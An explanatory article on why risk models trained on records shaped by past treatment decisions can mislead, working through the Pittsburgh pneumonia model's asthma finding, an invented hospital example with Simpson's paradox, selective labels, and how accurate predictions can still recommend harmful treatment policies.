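# When past decisions change the outcome a model learns to predict

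## What changes when a decision affects the outcome a model is trained on?

A risk model uses what an institution knows about a person to estimate the probability of some bad event, such as death, a heart attack, a missed court date or a new report of child abuse. Hospitals, courts and welfare agencies use these probabilities to choose whom to treat, detain or investigate. Developers fit the model to records of people whose outcomes they already know, but very often a doctor, judge or caseworker had intervened to change those outcomes. The model therefore predicts how people fare while such interventions continue, but the person reading the score usually wants to know how this patient or defendant will fare if nobody intervenes.

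In *Prognosis in medicine*, Hilden and Habbema (1987) divided a prognosis into the patient's data, the medical intervention, the outcome, and the associated probabilities and values. They wrote that "Prognosis cannot be divorced from contemplated medical action". A forecast for a patient always assumes some plan of care, even if nobody has written the plan down. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) repeat Hilden and Habbema's sentence in *The risks of risk assessment* and argue that most models now proposed for guiding treatment still don't account for this.

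### From records to a score

The training data is a table with one row per person. Some columns hold features, written X, such as age, diagnoses, previous arrests and earlier calls to a hotline. One column holds the outcome Y, which is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 otherwise. Training means choosing a formula whose output, for each combination of features x, is as close as possible to the frequency of Y = 1 among people with those features. That frequency is written P(Y = 1 | X = x), which means "the probability that Y is 1, given that X is x". A simple regression and a large neural network differ in how flexibly they can fit the data, but both estimate this quantity.

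Someone then has to turn the score into an action, most commonly by acting if it exceeds a threshold t. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, note that t may come from limited resources, such as beds or caseworkers, or from weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a miss. Real systems add one or two more steps. The Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges soon after an arrest, uses eight facts about criminal history plus the defendant's age to produce a score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. A locally written framework then converts these into a recommendation on release, bail and monitoring.

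Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), who ran a randomized trial of that tool in Utah, describe in *Triage Score* how people usually get from a score to an action. People take the score as the likelihood of the bad event if no one intervenes, so they read a high score as a recommendation to intervene. Imai and colleagues object that a high risk without intervention does not show that intervening would help. But the score may not be a risk without intervention in the first place. According to Liu and colleagues, the more common practice is to fit a model to all past records without explicitly accounting for past decisions.

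### Two possible outcomes, one record

To see what such a model has learned, it helps to have notation for outcomes that did not happen. Let "treatment" mean any decision that acts on a person and may change the outcome, such as intensive care, detention or a caseworker's visit. Let T be 1 for people who received the treatment and 0 for people who did not. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. If an outcome of 1 means death, a patient with Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0 would die without the treatment and survive with it.

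Nobody ever sees both. The observed outcome is whichever one the past decision happened to reveal:

Y = T · Y(1) + (1 − T) · Y(0)

For a treated person the second term is zero and the record contains Y(1), and for an untreated person it contains Y(0). *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) lists this equation among its assumptions under its usual name, consistency. The equation assumes that treating one person does not change another's outcome. That is reasonable for most investigations of families, but less reasonable for a hospital ward with one free bed.

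The untreated risk is P(Y(0) = 1 | X = x), the probability of the outcome for people with features x if none of them were treated. The risk under current care is P(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability of the outcome if institutions keep treating such people as they did when the records were collected. A model trained directly on the recorded outcomes estimates the risk under current care. The decision a model is meant to support determines whether it should predict one of these risks or a different one.

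QRISK3, a British calculator of a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, gives a risk that is easily mistaken for the risk without treatment. Doctors use it to decide whether to prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol. Its developers used data on people who were not taking statins at the start, but some began taking them during the follow-up, and the developers did not account for this. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) point out in *Prediction meets causal inference* that if statins work, the calculated risk must be lower than the untreated risk, and that a doctor who confuses the two may treat too few people.

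Sometimes the two risks are the same. If a model estimates the nutritional content of a meal from a photograph, no later decision will change the meal. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) call such targets decision-independent. They observe that laboratory experiments on how people use algorithms often rely on these targets, whereas deployed systems often predict things that the decision can change.

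### How far apart the two risks are

Take all the recorded people who share the features x. Some received the treatment and some did not, so their overall rate of bad outcomes is a weighted average of two rates:

observed risk = (share treated × risk among the treated) + (share untreated × risk among the untreated)

In symbols, writing e(x) for the share treated:

P(Y = 1 | x) = e(x) · P(Y = 1 | x, T = 1) + (1 − e(x)) · P(Y = 1 | x, T = 0)

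This relationship follows from arithmetic, so it holds whatever reasons doctors or judges had for treating the people they treated. But e(x) depends on the institution, which matters when reading a score. Two hospitals with identical patients and equally good treatment will record different risks if one treats more of those patients than the other.

The untreated risk is a similar average, except that the treated people now contribute the outcome they would have had without treatment. The untreated people contribute the same amount to both averages, so subtracting one average from the other removes them and leaves:

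untreated risk − observed risk = e(x) × (average reduction in risk among the people who received the treatment)

The gap is zero if nobody with those features received the treatment, or if it did nothing for them. It grows with the share treated and with the benefit, so the error can differ between people. *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (2022) also points out that the mismatch between the risk clinicians want to know and the data they have is worse for groups who are treated more often or benefit more. If the treatment does harm, the gap is negative and the records overstate the untreated risk.

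Simulations can show the size of the gap because whoever writes them knows both potential outcomes. Coston and colleagues simulated 100,000 cases in which treatment cut each person's risk to a tenth of what it was and 55% of people received it. The bad outcome occurred in 17% of cases, but it would have occurred in 40% without any treatment. Dividing that 23-point gap by the 55% who were treated gives a reduction of about 42 points per treated person. Treating everyone would have reduced risk by an average of 36 points. The reduction was larger among those treated because the simulated decision-makers tended to treat riskier cases.

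### An invented hospital

The numbers below are made up to keep the arithmetic easy, but the example is based on a real model of death from pneumonia. That model predicted a low risk for patients with asthma, apparently because they had received intensive care.

Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 pneumonia patients, 1,000 of whom also have asthma. The doctors regard asthma as a warning sign and send 90% of the asthma patients to intensive care. Asthma patients die at a rate of 5% with intensive care and 20% without it. Of the 9,000 patients without asthma, 10% go to intensive care, and the death rate in this group is 4% with intensive care and 8% without it.

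This example assumes that, within each group, who gets intensive care is unrelated to risk, as if the doctors looked only at the asthma entry and then drew lots. In a real hospital, sicker patients would tend to go first. Statisticians call such a difference between treated and untreated people confounding when it also affects the outcome. The example has no confounding, so the 100 asthma patients who stayed out of intensive care are a fair sample of all 1,000, and their 20% death rate is the untreated risk for the whole group. Likewise, 8% is the untreated risk for patients without asthma.

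| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Sent to intensive care | 900 | 900 |
| Deaths among those sent | 45 (5%) | 36 (4%) |
| Not sent | 100 | 8,100 |
| Deaths among those not sent | 20 (20%) | 648 (8%) |
| All recorded deaths | 65 | 684 |
| Risk under current care | 6.5% | 7.6% |
| Untreated risk | 20% | 8% |

In this example, 90% of asthma patients get intensive care, compared with 10% of other patients. The overall death rate is therefore 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5% for asthma patients and 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 8% = 7.6% for the others. A model trained only on asthma status and deaths will learn that asthma goes with a slightly lower risk of dying, which is a correct description of the records. But asthma patients are in more danger than the others if both groups get intensive care (5% against 4%), and in far more danger if neither does (20% against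 8%). This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs here because most of the asthma patients received intensive care and most of the others did not.

The gap formula accounts for the whole reversal. Intensive care lowers an asthma patient's risk by 15 points and 90% of them get it, so the records understate their untreated risk by 13.5 points. For the other patients, it lowers risk by 4 points and 10% get it, so the records understate their untreated risk by only 0.4 points.

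The recorded risk for asthma patients depends on how often doctors sent them to intensive care. If a share e went, the recorded risk would be 20% − e × 15%, which falls below the other group's 7.6% once e passes about 83%. Had the same doctors sent 80% of their asthma patients instead of 90%, the recorded risk would have been 8%, and asthma would have appeared to raise the risk slightly, even though nothing about asthma, pneumonia or intensive care had changed. More data of the same kind would not help, since ten million patients treated in the original proportions would again yield 6.5% and 7.6%, only with less statistical noise.

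### Missing outcomes and altered outcomes

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named a related problem that is often confused with this one. When a judge decides whether to release a defendant on bail, anyone can learn whether the defendant would have come back to court only if the judge releases them. The same problem arises in lending. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls consulting for a microlending company that had repayment data only for the loans its officers approved. If a model would have approved an applicant whom an officer refused, the company could not check whether the model was right.

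With selective labels, the outcome is missing after one of the decisions. In the invented hospital, the death column is complete, but 1,800 of its entries show what happened after intensive care. Coston and colleagues draw this distinction, describing a setting in which they observe an outcome for every case, but under different treatments.

Coston and colleagues studied more than 30,000 calls to the child-abuse hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which include both a selective label and an outcome that the decision can change. For each call, a worker decides whether to open an investigation. Removal of the child from the home is a selective label because the county can record it only for families it investigates. Another call about the same family within six months can follow any first call, but an investigation may have made it less likely. Coston and colleagues chose the repeat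 call as their outcome because removals give no information about the risk to children whose families the county doesn't investigate.

Both problems arise because only one potential outcome is observed for each person. Some authors therefore use one name for both. D'Amour applies "selective labels" to any case where the data for judging a new decision system came from the old one, which would include the invented hospital. This broad usage is defensible, but it hides a practical difference. Loan officers' records contain the right quantity, default on a granted loan, but only for an unrepresentative set of people. The hospital's records cover everybody but mix two quantities. The hospital's problem is also harder to notice, because its records have no blank outcomes to show that something is missing.

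In D'Amour's lending example, refusing a loan counts as the treatment. The outcome under refusal, Y(1), is known in advance because nobody can default on a loan they never got, so an analyst needs to consider only Y(0), the outcome if the loan is granted. In intensive care, a treated patient can still die, so Y(1) is also uncertain, and the recorded risk depends on both outcomes.

Detention before trial creates both problems. In the Utah trial, new arrests and missed court dates could not, by definition, occur while a defendant was in jail. A zero in the outcome column for that period reflects detention and doesn't show how the person would have behaved if released. But many defendants get out before the follow-up ends, because they pay bail or a later hearing changes the first decision. Imai and colleagues therefore have rearrests over two years both for people whom judges released outright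 and for people on whom judges set cash bail. Those later arrests are real outcomes, but time in jail may have altered them. Studies cited in *Compounding Injustice* (2020) found that pretrial detention raises the rate of re-arrest after the case has closed and reduces employment. Jail can thus lower the recorded risk while it lasts and raise it afterwards, so whether recorded risk is above or below untreated risk will depend on how long the follow-up runs.

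## What did the pneumonia model learn about asthma, and was intensive care the reason?

The invented hospital is a simplified version of a real project that ran at the University of Pittsburgh in the mid-1990s. Pneumonia had put more than 900,000 Americans in hospital in 1987, at a cost of over $3 billion, and the project's doctors wanted to find as many patients as possible who could safely stay at home. They worked with machine-learning researchers from Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University on a model that would estimate each arriving patient's risk of death, so that a doctor could consider home treatment if the risk was low.

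### Eight models of the same inpatients

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) took the patient records for *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* from a database that the company MediQual had compiled to compare death rates between hospitals. The database covered 78 hospitals in 23 states between July 1987 and December 1988. The researchers kept 14,199 adults who had come in from home or a nursing home with pneumonia as their main diagnosis, and left out people with HIV and anyone who had been in hospital in the previous week. They used 46 features for each patient, including age, breathing rate, blood tests, X-ray findings and a yes-or-no entry for asthma. The outcome was death in hospital within 60 days, and about 11% of the patients died.

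The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Since the goal was to pick people for home treatment, they judged each model by the patients it rated safest. They counted the deaths among the safest 10%, 20%, and so on up to 60%. For every model, fewer than 1.5% of the safest 30% had died. The eight error rates were so close that the researchers estimated a future study would need about 450,000 patients on average to distinguish logistic regression (a standard statistical method that adds up weighted features) from one of the other models.

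One of the eight methods produced if-then rules that a person can read. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues explained how they tuned it in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995). The project's clinicians wanted no more than about 1% of the patients in the low-risk group to have died, so the researchers made the program treat a death in that group as many times worse than a survivor in the high-risk group. At a ratio of 30 to 1, the rules placed 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients in the low-risk group, and 15 of them had died.

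### Nobody in the data was at home

That 1% is a death rate in hospital. Ambrosino and colleagues pointed out that a model for choosing home treatment should learn from people treated at home as well as in hospital, but their database held only inpatients. Using the model to send people home would mean assuming that patients with a very low death rate in hospital would do no worse outside it. The researchers planned to check this on patients from another study, Pneumonia PORT, which included people treated at home.

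Cooper and colleagues stated the same assumption two years later. They thought a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would be unethical, because some severely ill people would be sent home. They proposed instead to randomize the doctors, giving only some of them access to the model, and to compare their patients' outcomes. They also planned to use the PORT data to make separate predictions of a patient's outcome in hospital and at home.

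In the gap formula, the treatment here is admission to hospital, and every patient in the data received it. The share treated, e(x), is 1 for every kind of patient, so the recorded risk is lower than the risk at home by the full benefit of being in hospital. For someone with mild pneumonia, that benefit may be close to zero or even negative, because hospitals expose people to other infections. For someone who would die without close monitoring, it could be very large. In the invented hospital, the 100 asthma patients who stayed out of intensive care showed the untreated risk for the whole group. The Pittsburgh database includes only admitted patients, so nobody could work out from it how often any group would die at home.

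### The check that did not happen

*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports the PORT results for 2,287 patients from five institutions in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, some treated in hospital and some at home. The researchers also changed the outcome to a "dire outcome", defined as death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. This removes part of the problem, because a patient who goes into shock and survives thanks to intensive care now counts as a bad outcome, but a patient whom doctors send to intensive care purely as a precaution still counts as a good one.

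Cooper and colleagues did not carry out the plan to predict outcomes separately for home and hospital. Their best model was a neural network that learned to predict several related things at once, including where the patient was treated. Because the place of treatment was an output of the network and not an input, the network could not be used to compare the same patient's predicted outcomes at home and in hospital. When they estimated how much money the network would save, they again assumed that a patient moved from hospital to home would have the same outcome.

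Their published counts still allow a rough comparison. They tested the network on 686 patients and set its threshold so that about 1% of those it would send home had a dire outcome. The rest of this table comes from subtracting their figures from one another.

| | Network would send home | Network would admit |
|---|---|---|
| Treated at home | 262 patients, 2 dire outcomes (0.8%) | 18 patients, 3 dire outcomes (16.7%) |
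| Treated in hospital | 132 patients, 3 dire outcomes (2.3%) | 274 patients, 71 dire outcomes (25.9%) |

The assumption matters for the 132 patients whom doctors had admitted but the network would have sent home. They did somewhat worse in hospital than the 262 patients with similarly low scores did at home, possibly because the doctors had noticed something about them that the network missed. But the two groups had only five dire outcomes between them, so chance could easily have produced the difference.

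Cooper and colleagues had outside support from one controlled trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients. In that trial, giving clinicians the output of a model that predicted death reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being. This is good evidence that doctors can safely send more low-risk patients home, at least when they use that model and are free to overrule it. The trial doesn't show what would happen to a small group, such as people with asthma, whose scores might be misleading.

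### The asthma rule

Neither the 1995 paper nor the 1997 paper mentions a strange result about asthma. Ambrosino and colleagues printed two sample rules. One predicts low risk for patients under 23 with enough oxygen in their blood, and the other predicts high risk for patients with very low blood pressure.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, published in 2015 by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, made the project well known. Rich Caruana, who was at Carnegie Mellon in the 1990s, had worked on the project's neural networks. According to the paper, the rule learner found on one of the pneumonia datasets that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. The paper's explanation was that doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their risk fell below average. If a hospital had used such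 a model to choose whom to treat at home, it might have sent home the people who most needed to be admitted.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned that asthma lowers risk, since they trained on the same data. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they worried that they couldn't read a network to find out what else needed correcting. They wondered, for example, whether a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk because doctors treat pregnant women more aggressively. So they chose logistic regression, although it was less accurate. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the whole effect was in one weight that a person could find and change.

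Caruana and colleagues report how much that choice lowered AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient who had the bad outcome above a random patient who did not. On one dataset the neural networks reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. These figures are often repeated with the asthma story, but they seem to come from other patients, since they match the 2005 results on the PORT data, where the best network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774 at predicting dire outcomes. On the 14,199 inpatients, the networks led by only about 0.02.

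Even on the PORT data, choosing logistic regression over a neural network seems to sacrifice less accuracy than the scores of 0.77 and 0.86 suggest. Cooper and colleagues found that logistic regression scored 0.829 when trained on 800 patients but 0.774 when trained on all 1,601, and they suspected their feature selection was the cause. The rule learner, which produces a readable model, scored 0.851 on the same test, statistically indistinguishable from the best network. They list asthma among the available features but report no odd result about it, and they mention no decision against neural networks. They recommend looking for the most accurate model possible, and Caruana is one of the co-authors. The 1997 paper does list the difficulty of inspecting a network, or of building medical knowledge into one, among the method's weaknesses.

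In 2015 Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the data on the 14,199 inpatients with a newer method. Their additive model gives each feature its own graph of risk points, adds a few graphs for pairs of features, and sums the points to get a prediction. It reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which average many decision trees and are harder to interpret. The model again assigned a lower risk of death to patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, reach care earlier and get more aggressive treatment, but left that for further investigation.

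### How much the asthma graph can show

A negative asthma score in an additive model is weaker evidence than the original rule. The rule compares all asthma patients with everyone else, while the additive model's score applies after the other 45 features have contributed their points. One of those features counts how many of ten listed diseases, including asthma, a patient has. A patient whose only other illness is asthma therefore gets points for having one disease and loses some because that disease is asthma. If asthma is less deadly than the other nine, which include cancer, kidney failure and heart failure, its score would be negative even if asthma had no effect on a patient's overall chance of dying.

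There is a different reason to doubt the explanation for the chest pain graph. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017), patients with chest pain, like people with heart disease, already have doctors and probably get to care faster. The 2015 feature list has "history of chest pain", but Cooper and colleagues' description of the same 46 features has pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself often causes. If that's what the hospitals recorded, the feature is a symptom of the current illness and has little to do with a long history of heart trouble, so the explanation seems less likely.

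### Did the asthma patients go to intensive care?

Caruana and colleagues present the intensive care explanation as fact, but they don't report how many of the asthma patients went to intensive care or how their death rate compared with that of asthma patients on an ordinary ward. The 46 features don't include intensive care, and the papers from 1995, 1997 and 2005 don't report how many asthma patients received it.

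Caruana gave a more cautious version in a conference abstract two years later. He recalled that when the team asked about the rule at the next project meeting, the doctors thought it was probably a true pattern. They regarded asthma as a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so patients with asthma had probably been admitted to hospital immediately, "or possibly even" to intensive care. He added that people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing, so they tend to seek help sooner.

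So the evidence for intensive care is the judgement of experienced doctors about what had probably happened in 78 hospitals. Their judgement carries some weight, since they knew how their colleagues treated such patients. But the more cautious version explains less than it seems to. All 14,199 patients were in hospital, so admission alone can't have given those with asthma an advantage. Faster or more intensive treatment could have done so, and so could a tendency to admit people with asthma when their pneumonia was milder.

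The PORT data could have helped, because it recorded both asthma and the reason for any admission to intensive care, but Cooper and colleagues did not publish a comparison of the two. They listed the features that three of their models had selected, and asthma is in none of the lists, including the logistic regression's list of 102. This suggests that asthma had no strong link with dire outcomes in that group, in either direction. The evidence is weak because the outcome included some intensive care, and there may have been few asthma patients among the 1,601 in the training data.

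### Other reasons for the pattern

Age is an obvious candidate explanation. Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues (2014), in *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, followed 4,079 pneumonia patients in Spain over 12 years, 139 of whom had asthma. The patients with asthma were 57 years old on average, compared with 66 for the rest, and were less likely to smoke. The age difference alone could therefore produce the original rule, which ignored age. Age is a less convincing explanation for the additive model's result, because that model scored age separately.

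Another possibility is that doctors admit asthma patients who are less ill than their other patients. A doctor who sees asthma as a warning sign may admit a patient with asthma and mild pneumonia but send home a similar patient without asthma, who then never enters the database. Terraneo and colleagues did find that their asthma patients had milder pneumonia on arrival, by two standard severity scores and a measure of blood oxygen.

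Differences in severity could also explain the death rates in the invented hospital. Suppose that neither asthma nor intensive care affects anyone's risk of death, and that 2% of patients with mild pneumonia die, compared with 12% of those with severe pneumonia. If 55% of the asthma patients have mild pneumonia, their death rate is 0.55 × 2% + 0.45 × 12% = 6.5%. If 44% of the other patients do, theirs is 0.44 × 2% + 0.56 × 12% = 7.6%. These are the same two rates as before, so an analyst who had only asthma status and deaths could not tell this hospital from the earlier one.

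The Pittsburgh models did include many signs of severity, such as breathing rate and blood acidity, which should have removed part of this effect. But Cooper and colleagues note that the database recorded the most abnormal value from the first 48 hours in hospital, by which time treatment had begun. It also did not distinguish normal values from unrecorded ones.

The second flaw also affects the asthma entry, because "no asthma" could mean only that the notes didn't mention it. Staff may have been less likely to write down a history of asthma for someone who arrived in shock than for someone well enough to answer questions. Asthma would then appear more often in the records of survivors. Doctors may also have mistaken some asthma attacks for pneumonia, since both cause breathlessness and the database didn't require an X-ray to confirm the diagnosis. None of these studies measured how often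 either error occurred.

Steroids are another possible explanation, because many people with asthma inhale them to reduce inflammation. In the Spanish study, 53% of the asthma patients used them, compared with 17% of the others. But Terraneo and colleagues found no difference in outcomes between the asthma patients who used steroids and those who didn't, though with 139 people they could have detected only a large difference.

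Overall, the asthma patients in that study died and needed mechanical ventilation about as often as the others. This fits neither a strong protective effect nor a strong harmful one. At the Pittsburgh death rate, about 15 of 139 patients would die, so the study could have missed a modest difference. The result still counts slightly against the idea that asthma protects people, because the asthma patients were nine years younger and less ill, and so should have died less often even if asthma gave no protection.

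### Larger studies of asthma and severe infection

In *Asthma is associated with a lower risk of sepsis and sepsis-related mortality*, Zein, Love and Erzurum (2017) reported that patients with asthma were less likely to die of sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. This is much closer to the Pittsburgh pattern. Their main sample, described in Zein and Erzurum's summary for the Cleveland Clinic, came from American hospital records for 2012. It had 23,386 patients with asthma and 203,603 without, all in hospital with pneumonia, a urinary infection or a skin infection. The researchers excluded current and former smokers to avoid confusing asthma with lung damage from smoking. The results held in four other datasets.

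The asthma patients were also less likely to go to intensive care. After adjustment for age, sex, income, race and other illnesses, their odds of admission were 0.80 times those of other patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.64 to 0.99. If asthma patients had survived because doctors sent more of them to intensive care, that ratio should have been above 1. Doctors in 2012 may have managed asthma differently from doctors in 1987, and the upper end of the interval is close to no difference. But Zein and Erzurum found the lower risk in each type of infection separately. Doctors have much less reason to worry about asthma in a patient with an infected leg than in one with pneumonia, so special care for pneumonia patients can't be the whole explanation.

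They suggest that asthma keeps parts of the immune system permanently active, which might help the body clear bacteria sooner. But their data, like the Pittsburgh data, contain only inpatients, so the same selection could produce the result if doctors admit people with asthma more readily for any infection. Selection could also explain the lower rate of intensive care.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, studied only patients already in intensive care with severe sepsis. The risk of dying within 28 days was more than 30% lower for patients with stable asthma than for patients without asthma, while those having an asthma attack did worse. Admission to intensive care can't explain the difference, because all the patients were already there. Selection still could, if doctors move patients with asthma to intensive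 care at an earlier stage of illness.

By contrast, genetic evidence links asthma to a higher risk of sepsis, including sepsis from pneumonia. Dave (2024), in *Asthma Linked to Increased Risk of Sepsis, finds Mendelian Randomized Study*, reports on research that used inherited variants associated with asthma. People receive these variants at random from their parents, so the method is less vulnerable to differences in care. Zein and Erzurum acknowledge that earlier studies had also found more invasive infections in people with asthma. These findings and the contrary results could both be true if asthma makes serious infection more likely but doctors also admit people with asthma sooner, so that the average hospitalized patient with asthma is less ill than the average one without it.

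### What a low score would mean for a patient with asthma

Intensive care may have contributed to the Pittsburgh pattern, but nobody has shown that it did, and selection of milder cases explains the later studies at least as well as intensive care does. It would help most to know what share of the asthma patients in the 14,199-patient dataset went to intensive care, and the death rates at similar severity for those who went and those who did not.

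Using the model is dangerous under either explanation, but the degree of danger differs. If intensive care kept the asthma patients alive, a low score is badly misleading for an asthma patient whom a doctor is thinking of sending home. If doctors had admitted milder cases, the score is about right for asthma patients like those in the records, but too low for those with worse pneumonia, unless the other features capture the difference. If asthma actually helps people fight infection, the score may be correct.

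The right way to correct the model therefore also depends on the explanation. Caruana and colleagues suggest either removing the asthma graph, so that asthma makes no difference to the score, or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Removing it would be appropriate if asthma patients had been less ill on admission. If intensive care had saved them, the graph should be redrawn, and the expert would have to decide how much asthma raises the risk, because no patient in the database was treated at home.

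## Why can an accurate model recommend a harmful policy?

The asthma pattern was in the Pittsburgh records, whatever its cause, and a model that reproduced it predicted well for patients who kept getting the same care. Using those predictions to change the care would have been dangerous. Nobody knows how many deaths that would have caused in Pittsburgh, but we can calculate the number for the invented hospital, where the death rates with and without intensive care are given.

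### When the riskier group gets the lower score

Let u be a group's untreated risk, e the share treated, and b the benefit of treatment, meaning the number of points by which treatment lowers the risk. Without confounding, the gap formula becomes:

observed risk = u − e·b

The product e·b is the part of the risk that past treatment removed from the records, or the masking for short. Now suppose group A has a higher untreated risk than group B. A model trained on the records will still score A lower if u(A) − e(A)·b(A) is smaller than u(B) − e(B)·b(B). Rearranging gives the condition for a reversal:

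e(A)·b(A) − e(B)·b(B) > u(A) − u(B)

The riskier group ranks lower when its extra masking exceeds its extra untreated risk. In the invented hospital, the masking is 13.5 points for asthma patients and 0.4 for the others, a difference of 13.1 points. The asthma patients' untreated risk is only 12 points higher, so the model ranks them 1.1 points lower, at 6.5% compared with 7.6% for the others.

Good past decisions make a reversal more likely. Doctors who can tell which patients are in danger treat more of them, which raises e, and they choose treatments that work, which raises b. In Coston and colleagues' simulation, treatment cut each person's risk to a tenth. With a treatment that effective, a group with an untreated risk of 40% would have a recorded risk of 11.2% if doctors treated 80% of its members. A group with an untreated risk of 20% would have a recorded risk of 14.6% if doctors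 treated 30% of its members. The first group would look safer because doctors had recognized its higher risk and treated more of its members.

### Deaths under three policies

Doctors at the invented hospital filled 1,800 intensive care places, half of them with asthma patients. Suppose the hospital keeps 1,800 places but lets a model decide who gets them.

| How the hospital fills the places | Places for asthma patients | Places for others | Deaths, asthma patients | Deaths, others | All deaths |
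|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 900 | 900 | 65 | 684 | 749 |
| Highest recorded risk first | 0 | 1,800 | 200 | 648 | 848 |
| Highest untreated risk first | 1,000 | 800 | 50 | 688 | 738 |

A hospital that allocates places by recorded risk gives them all to patients without asthma, because their recorded risk is 7.6%, compared with 6.5% for patients with asthma. Among the 900 asthma patients who lose their places, 135 more die. Among the 900 other patients who gain places, 36 fewer die, so the policy causes 99 more deaths overall. Allocating places by untreated risk instead saves 11 lives compared with usual care. The doctors' simple rule about asthma had already achieved most of the possible benefit, so a model could prevent few further deaths but could cause many more.

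Ranking by untreated risk works here because the group in more danger also benefits more from intensive care. When that isn't so, even a correct ranking can lead to harm. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy to relieve the symptoms of advanced lung cancer. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. A clinician might not give them radiotherapy, thinking they won't live long enough to benefit. But fast-growing tumours are more sensitive to radiation, so the clinician would withhold it from the patients it helps most.

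van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when such a policy does harm. They considered a treatment that doctors used to give to everyone or to no one, and a model that leads them to give it to only one of two groups. The new policy harms a group if it takes away a treatment that was helping them, or introduces one that makes them worse. The model's accuracy doesn't appear in this condition. High accuracy on past records, including records from other hospitals, therefore doesn't guarantee that patients will do better. The model can even go on looking accurate after doctors adopt it, since withholding an effective treatment helps a bad prognosis come true.

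### Why a better model does not help

Developers usually respond to a misleading model by collecting more data or using a more flexible algorithm. Both can bring the score closer to the risk under current care, but in the invented hospital a perfect estimate of that risk leads to 848 deaths.

In this example, choosing the model with the higher AUC leads to the worse policy. On the hospital's records, the scores 6.5% and 7.6% have an AUC of 0.507, barely above chance, because asthma alone is a weak predictor of death there. The untreated risks, 20% and 8%, have an AUC of 0.493 because they rank the asthma patients as higher risk, and those patients died slightly less often. A developer who compared the two AUCs would reject the untreated risks, even though using them leads to fewer deaths (738).

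Removing asthma from the model, one of the fixes Caruana and colleagues suggested, would give every patient the same score of about 7.5%. If the hospital then filled its places at random, about 828 patients would die. That is 20 fewer than with the more accurate model, but 79 more than when the doctors decided for themselves.

A flexible algorithm may also find more of these misleading patterns. If doctors almost always treat a small group, a simple model may average it in with everyone else, while a flexible one can learn the group's low death rate. The most accurate model that Caruana and colleagues trained on the Pittsburgh data also scored asthma as protective. *From algorithms to action* concludes that the gap between accuracy and usefulness "is not resolved by larger datasets, more flexible prediction algorithms" or even a new study of the model in use. It adds that the American Joint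 Committee on Cancer's checklist for endorsing risk models doesn't protect patients either, because a model can satisfy every item and still lead to worse treatment.

### When the ranking survives

Masking leaves the ranking intact if doctors treated the same share of every group and the treatment removed the same proportion of everyone's risk. If that proportion is r, the benefit b equals r·u, and so:

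observed risk = u − e·r·u = u·(1 − e·r)

Because e and r are the same for everybody, each score is the untreated risk multiplied by one constant. Suppose the hospital had sent half of each group to intensive care, and intensive care had halved the risk of death. The recorded risks would be 15% and 6%, three quarters of the untreated risks of 20% and 8%. The higher-risk group would still have the higher score, so a hospital with a fixed number of places would give them to the right patients.

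A hospital that uses a threshold could still go wrong, because the scores are lower than patients' risk without treatment. If it offers intensive care to anyone who scores above 10%, it will miss a patient whose score is 9% but whose untreated risk is 12%. A doctor who used the score to tell a patient what would happen without treatment would also be too optimistic.

Some treatments may reduce risk by roughly the same proportion in all patients. Treatment rates are much less likely to be equal, because doctors try to treat the patients who need treatment. The ranking can still be correct if benefits or treatment rates differ somewhat, as long as the extra masking in higher-risk patients is smaller than their extra untreated risk, but we can't check this from the recorded outcomes alone.

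### The reasons for treating are a separate source of error

So far the invented hospital has had no confounding. If a treatment works, it makes the people who received it look safer than they would have been without it. But if doctors chose the sickest patients, those same people will look more dangerous than the rest. For patients who share the same features:

treated death rate − untreated death rate = (extra untreated risk of the people treated) − (benefit of treatment to those people)

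Suppose that half of the 1,000 asthma patients are severely ill, with an untreated risk of death of 32%, and half are mildly ill, with an untreated risk of 8%. The average untreated risk is still 20%, and intensive care still removes three quarters of any patient's risk. But the doctors now send all the severe cases to intensive care and none of the mild ones. The severe cases in intensive care and the mild cases on the ward both die at a rate of 8%. Intensive care seems to have no effect, because it lowers the severe patients' risk by 24 points, exactly as much as their untreated risk exceeded that of the mild patients.

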